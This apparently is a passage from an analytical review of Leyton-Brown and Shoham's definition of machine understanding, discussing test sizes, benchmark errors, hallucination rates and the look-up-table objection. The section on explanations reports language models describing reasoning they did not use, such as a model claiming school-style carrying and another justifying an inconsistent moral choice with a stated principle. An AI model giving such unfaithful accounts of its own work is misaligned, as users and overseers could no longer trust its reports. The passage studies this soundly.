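As printed, an agent would fail the condition for giving a good explanation. A perfect procedure that covered half the scope would add 0.5 to what should be the rate of ridiculous answers, and 0.5 is far above any sensible limit.

Leyton-Brown and Shoham's main example is a scope that is half multiplication and half literature. The agent states its procedure for multiplication, which covers half the scope (*p* = 0.5), so the tester asks only about literature. Uncertainty about literature affects only half of the total, so the margin of error is half as wide. Halving the margin for the average score would normally take four times as many questions, because that margin shrinks with the square root of *n*, so each literature question counts as about four ordinary ones. The margin for ridiculous answers shrinks almost in proportion to *n*,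 so there each literature question counts as about two.

That cuts the test for ridiculous answers from about 5,800 questions to 2,900, a useful but modest reduction. Explanations would have to cover 83% of the scope to cut the test to 1,000 questions and 98% to cut it to 100, although Leyton-Brown and Shoham write that "an explanation is worth a thousand questions". Explanations would hardly shorten the test for a scope like contract law, where few questions have an unambiguous procedure.

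### Whether the agent does what its explanation says

When an agent explains an answer, Leyton-Brown and Shoham assume that it really used the procedure it states and that it would reliably apply that procedure to every question covered. They acknowledge that both assumptions are substantive.

Even in simple arithmetic, language models can violate the assumption that they use the procedure they explain. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the model adds 36 and 59 using parallel paths, including one that estimates the sum and another that works out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model describes the method taught in school, which involves carrying the 1.

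But the proof of Theorem 2 uses only the agent's score on the covered questions, whichever procedure the agent used. If adding along parallel paths always gives the same answers as carrying the 1, the false explanation does no harm to the test. This fits Leyton-Brown and Shoham's view that an agent's internal workings don't matter. They could have dropped the assumption about use, and the proof would then depend on the assumption about reliability.

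Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested something close to that assumption. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When the models had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the time both at producing examples and at editing them. They were wrong about 28% of the time when judging whether something was an example. Mancoridis and colleagues report this last rate as 0.55 because they doubled it so that 1 would mean random guessing. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't fit it, and then recognized that they didn't rhyme.

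Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages of legend. They also argue that an explanation is better evidence about people than about machines, because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways and a good exam question rules them all out. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will give that definition and write haikus to match. If models can misunderstand in ways that people don't, a correct definition may be weak evidence of how they will use the concept.

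A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students often memorize definitions they can't apply, and that the study by Mancoridis and colleagues has no human comparison group. Both criticisms are fair. The lack of a comparison group weakens the claim that no human would make these mistakes, but it matters less for Procedure 5.1, which requires the agent to be reliable whether or not people are. The post also mistakenly halves the error rates for producing and editing examples, which the study hadn't doubled. A more serious limitation is that a definition of "analogy" is hardly an unambiguous procedure, though a definition of an ABAB rhyme scheme comes close. The models are also from 2024 and early 2025, so the error rates may be out of date.

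Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, studied 18 newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted how it would answer a similar question, first without seeing the explanation and then with it. Across 7,000 pairs of questions, seeing the explanations improved the predictors' accuracy by between 11% and 37% of the maximum possible improvement, depending on the model. Procedure 5.1 in effect assumes 100%. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the answer wrong. For instance, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive on and kill four men rather than swerve into four women, citing the principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve into the men when the researchers swapped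 the two groups.

Mayne and colleagues present these results as good news because the explanations helped, and helped slightly more than those written by other models. But the explanations were ordinary prose about matters of judgement, so the results are only indirect evidence about explanations in Leyton-Brown and Shoham's strict sense.

Developers can train models to be more consistent. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model when its stated rules for refusing requests matched its behavior. A second model that used those rules to predict the first model's refusals improved from 36% to 92%.

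Leyton-Brown and Shoham say they will discuss how to relax the assumption about reliability in their closing section, but they never do. Suppose the agent in the multiplication example departs from its stated procedure on 5% of multiplication questions. Its average over the whole scope falls by at most 0.025, which rarely matters. But if those answers are ridiculous, its rate of ridiculous answers is at least 0.025, nearly fifty times the limit. Even an agent that never gave a ridiculous answer about literature could stay within the limit only if it gave one on no more than about one in 960 multiplication questions. To confirm that it did, the tester would need about 2,900 multiplication questions, as many as the explanation had saved.

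A tester who accepts the multiplication procedure as correct can run it on a computer to mark the multiplication answers, without paying a human judge. If the tester asks 100,000 multiplication questions, finds no ridiculous answers, and allots half of δ to each subject, the agent can pass with about 3,700 clean literature answers. At $10 each, judging them costs $37,000, compared with $58,000 for the shortest test without explanations. The agent doesn't have to explain its methods, and the tester doesn't have to trust any explanation it gives.

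## Whether language models pass, and how the paper has been received

Leyton-Brown and Shoham conclude that LLMs meet their definition of understanding in very narrow scopes, such as the capitals of countries, but "invariably fail in larger or more demanding scopes". They did not run their own test on a model. Their evidence is one conversation with ChatGPT from 19 November 2023, which they say is not a rare case, though they give no failure rate.

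### A puzzle about three events

The conversation is about three events. Event B happened during A, and C started after A did and ended before B did. The user asks whether B or C started first.

The right answer is that there is no way to tell whether C started before or after B. Suppose A runs from noon to ten o'clock and B from four to eight. C then has to start after noon and end before eight. It could run from one to two, starting before B, or from five to six, starting after B.

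ChatGPT replied that C must have started after B because C ended before B, and gave the order as B, C, A. The inference is invalid, and the order contradicts ChatGPT's statement a few lines earlier that A started first. When the user asked if it was sure and reminded it that events have duration, ChatGPT apologized and gave a new order, A, C, B, just as confidently.

Neither answer is obviously ridiculous in the paper's sense. The appendix containing the conversation is headed "Wrong Answers and Bogus Explanations", and the definition tolerates some wrong answers. The first answer contradicts itself, so it is a good candidate for a score of 0. In the second, the model puts A in the right place and then guesses, as many people in a hurry would.

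Procedure 4.1 fails an agent that gives even one ridiculous answer in a random sample of up to 18 questions, so a single question can be enough. An agent within the limit would answer a single randomly drawn question ridiculously at most about once in 1,900 tries. But Leyton-Brown and Shoham didn't draw this question at random from a stated scope. They presumably chose it because ChatGPT got it wrong, and a determined examiner can find a question that almost anyone would get wrong.

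In their closing discussion, Leyton-Brown and Shoham call LLMs "unreliable, occasionally downright ridiculous, unpredictable, opaque, and non-explainable". Some of these complaints don't affect whether LLMs understand by the paper's definition. Opacity can't count against a system if only its answers matter, and an agent that doesn't explain itself must take a longer test, though not a harder one.

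### How the models of 2024 did on easy questions

Better evidence about the models of that period comes from a study of old, easy benchmarks. Leading models scored about 95% on some of these, and researchers tended to blame the remaining errors on faulty questions. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*. They gave several models the same questions from fifteen benchmarks, ranging from one-step arithmetic to reading comprehension. If any model disagreed with the answer key, they inspected the question by hand, then corrected the key or discarded the question.

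They discarded 27 of 300 arithmetic word problems in one benchmark, SVAMP, as faulty and corrected the answers to 3 more. Because a tenth of the questions had faults, nobody could use the original benchmark to check for a failure rate of 0.00052. Newer benchmarks have this problem too. According to Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs*, researchers who examined thousands of benchmarks found that as many as one in twenty were invalid.

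The models still made mistakes on the corrected questions. Of the 2,752 questions that didn't involve images, OpenAI's o1, at its highest setting, got 13 wrong (0.5%), the fewest of any model. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from the same month as the paper, got 53 wrong (1.9%). Even the weakest model was right about 90% of the time, so every model would have met a passing grade of 0.7.

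The result therefore depends on how many of o1's 13 errors were ridiculous. Suppose the 2,752 questions were a random sample from one broad scope. If at least 6 of the errors were ridiculous, o1 would fail Procedure 4.1. If fewer were, the result would be inconclusive. Even with no ridiculous answers, o1 couldn't have passed, because the upper bound would be 0.0011, about twice the limit.

Vendrow and colleagues don't grade the errors by severity, but their examples vary a lot. In one question, somebody stirs coffee with a pen and regrets doing so because "it got full of ink". Most of the models took "it" to be the pen, a mistake that a person reading quickly might also make.

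Other errors are harder to excuse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly worked out that 4,422 students need 737 buses with six seats each, but then rounded 737 up to 738 because, it said, there can't be a fraction of a bus. On similar problems whose answer was a prime number, it made this mistake 20% of the time. A tester who scores answers by how close they are to the correct number would give 738 nearly full marks, while one who reads the reasoning might give it 0.

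Gemini 1.5 Pro, like ChatGPT, had trouble with the order of events. When the researchers asked which of two events happened second, it would correctly identify the first event and then give that one as its answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro and two other models got more than 85% of such questions wrong. If these answers score 0, a model would exceed the limit even in a history scope where only one question in 1,600 has this form. For these models at least, the 2024 verdict looks right in any scope broad enough to include such questions.

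The results also give some support to the claim that models pass in narrow scopes. On the three simplest arithmetic benchmarks, 11 of the 24 models and settings answered all 421 questions correctly. But a perfect run of that length only shows that the rate of ridiculous answers is below about 0.7%, nearly fourteen times the limit. A perfect run of 500 would bring this down to 0.6%. (Capital cities are easier to check, since a tester can ask about every country.)

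Vendrow and colleagues' rule is stricter than Leyton-Brown and Shoham's in one respect, because a model passes a benchmark only if it makes no errors, ridiculous or not. But the rule is also more lenient, because a model can pass by answering only a few hundred questions.

### Newer models

Developers now publish error rates on factual questions, but they are hard to compare with the definition. The blog post *GPT‑5.2* (2025) repeats figures that Mashable took from OpenAI's documentation. GPT-5.2 Thinking had an average hallucination rate of 10.9%, compared with 12.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 16.8% for GPT-5 Thinking. A rate of 10.9% is about 210 times the ridiculousness threshold, so the model would fail if even one hallucination in 200 were ridiculous. But the published rate doesn't separate ridiculous hallucinations from mild ones, such as a publication date that is off by a year.

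Anthropic uses a net score, correct answers minus incorrect ones, according to the summary *Honesty & Hallucinations*. This score doesn't distinguish a model that answers 40 questions out of 100 correctly and abstains on the rest from one that gets 70 right and 30 wrong, which is the difference that matters most here. If "I don't know" earns 0.3, the first model averages 0.58, below a passing grade of 0.7. The second reaches 0.7 but fails if more than about one in 580 of its wrong answers is ridiculous.

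Some recent models guess more readily. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions when it can't look anything up. It gives more correct answers but also more incorrect ones, and its net score is slightly lower. Claude Fable 5 ranked first for factual recall on the AA-Omniscience benchmark, but *Behold Mythos!* puts it only 15th on the measure of how often a model answers wrongly when it could have admitted ignorance. However, a well-informed model's bad guess may be plausible, which makes it wrong but not ridiculous.

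A perfect run of 500 questions does not show that a model will be reliable in other settings. OpenAI cautions similarly about its alignment tests in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), writing that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

It can also be unclear which version of a model produced a score. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) quotes a disclaimer that the scores are "the maximum at any effort", meaning the best result across settings for how much the model thinks. The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune that the system card doesn't always explain properly how OpenAI ran its evaluations. Someone applying the definition would have to choose the setting beforehand, because taking the best of several results gives a model extra chances to pass.

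The choice of system matters even more when tools are involved. *Machine understanding*, a review by Chen, Grimm and colleagues that appeared online in May 2026, distinguishes a class of systems such as LLMs, one trained system such as GPT-4, and a trained system with access to resources such as the internet. Leyton-Brown and Shoham's verdict is about the class, but a tester can only question particular systems. GPT-5.2's hallucination rate fell when it could browse the web, so the same model might pass only with web access.

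None of these figures shows whether current models pass in a broad subject, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer versions since. Models can now average 0.7 in many subjects without much difficulty. Measuring how often they give ridiculous answers would require running the full test, which would be expensive for a university department but not for a company that trains these models.

Leyton-Brown and Shoham mention a variant, which they call an edge case, that could produce a very different verdict. If all the questions in a scope are open problems, the tester could judge the agent by its best answer instead of its average. They credit Scott Aaronson with the observation that anyone who settled whether P = NP would need no further evidence of understanding the theory of computing. The agent could fail on any number of the other open problems without penalty, although the ridiculousness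 condition would still apply unless the tester dropped it.

### Whether a look-up table could pass

Suppose a system did pass. Many philosophers would still want to know how it got its answers. Chen and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of measurements for one second, two seconds and so on, and it gets 83% of the answers right on some assessment. EQUATION calculates

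*d* = ½*gt*²,

where *d* is the distance, *g* the acceleration due to gravity and *t* the time. It ignores air resistance, so it gets only 76% right. A scientist who goes by scores would credit LOOK-UP with the deeper understanding. One who looks inside would choose EQUATION, because it represents how distance depends on time.

Both LOOK-UP and EQUATION could pass under Leyton-Brown and Shoham's definition. Suppose LOOK-UP says "I don't know" to the questions it can't answer, scoring 0.3 for each, and EQUATION's errors are near misses worth 0.5 each. Both then average 0.88, and neither gives a ridiculous answer. The definition also doesn't allow for degrees of understanding, so it can't rank one above the other.

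The ability-based reply is that the scope is too small. If the tester asks about every hundredth of a second up to ten seconds, a table with an entry for each whole second covers only ten of the 1,000 questions. LOOK-UP's average drops to 0.31, while EQUATION performs as before. Chen and colleagues accept that an ability-based account can favor EQUATION by testing both systems on times that aren't in the table.

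But a wider scope can also make EQUATION fail. Its formula predicts that an object falls 17.6 kilometers in a minute, whereas a skydiver in free fall covers about 3. That's an absurd answer if the subject is how things fall through air. EQUATION might still understand the narrower subject of how things fall in a vacuum. Chen and colleagues regard this as a major challenge for ability-based accounts, because a tester sees only some of a system's performance and has to decide which ability to credit it with.

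The philosopher Ned Block suggested in 1981 that a system relying on look-up tables might mimic intelligence without understanding anything. Someone could build such a table for arithmetic. There are about four trillion ways to choose two whole numbers up to a million and one of the four operations, so at eight bytes per answer the table would take up 32 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. This table would understand whole-number arithmetic under the paper's definition.

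Nobody could build a lookup table for open-ended conversation. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰ strings of twenty words, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most are gibberish, but even a tiny fraction is far too many to store. So any real system that passes in a broad enough scope must work out at least some of its answers.

Someone with a model-based account can accept all of this and still disagree. On that view, understanding consists in having the right things inside the system, and good answers are evidence that they are there. A table containing every answer would provide the same evidence but, on this view, understand nothing, whereas Leyton-Brown and Shoham would say that it understood. Asking more questions could not settle the disagreement, because the table and a system with the right things inside are assumed to answer every question identically.

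Leyton-Brown and Shoham count looking something up in a definitive table as a good explanation, and for some subjects, such as capital cities, there is no other kind. But this makes capital cities an odd example of a scope that LLMs understand, since most people would say that someone *knows* the capitals. Leyton-Brown and Shoham insist that there is no understanding without knowledge, which is plausible, but it doesn't follow that knowledge is enough for understanding.

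A formula is easier to adapt to new circumstances than a table. To predict falls on the Moon, EQUATION needs only a new value for *g*, while LOOK-UP needs a new set of measurements. The philosopher James Woodward, whom Chen and colleagues cite, ties understanding to questions about what would have happened if things had been different. A tester can add such questions to the scope, but choosing them requires some prior idea of what a system that understood the subject should get right. Chen and colleagues leave open whether ability-based and model-based accounts then converge in practice.

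Looking inside a model to judge whether it understands has its own difficulties. Chen and colleagues point out that we might hesitate to say that someone who often misapplies Newton's law of gravitation understands it, even if their brain encodes it. They also describe a system that predicted taxi routes well, although the street map implied by its predictions contained impossible streets. The researchers who studied the system had reconstructed the map from those predictions, so even this finding about its "world model" was based on its behavior.

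Other possible requirements have nothing to do with answers. Chen and colleagues quote the example of a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that the girl doesn't know what love is. The daughter might answer every question about love correctly and still lack the experience her mother has in mind. Leyton-Brown and Shoham's definition would then count her as understanding love.

### Reception

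The paper seems to have drawn very little published response. There appears to be no published critique, and nobody seems to have run either of its procedures on a model. Leyton-Brown and Shoham do thank Judea Pearl, Joseph Halpern, Ernest Davis and several others for comments. Researchers do related work under the heading of reliability, including Vendrow and colleagues' study and *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025). The latter treats reliability as a problem of statistical inference and contrasts this with the single benchmark scores that developers publish.

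Leyton-Brown and Shoham are not among the 168 references in Chen and colleagues' review, where one would most expect to find the paper. The review classifies accounts of machine understanding and cites Bender and Koller as well as Mitchell and Krakauer. Chen and colleagues also remark that extending the Turing test from intelligence to understanding "would yield an ability-based account of understanding", though Leyton-Brown and Shoham had posted such an account two years earlier.
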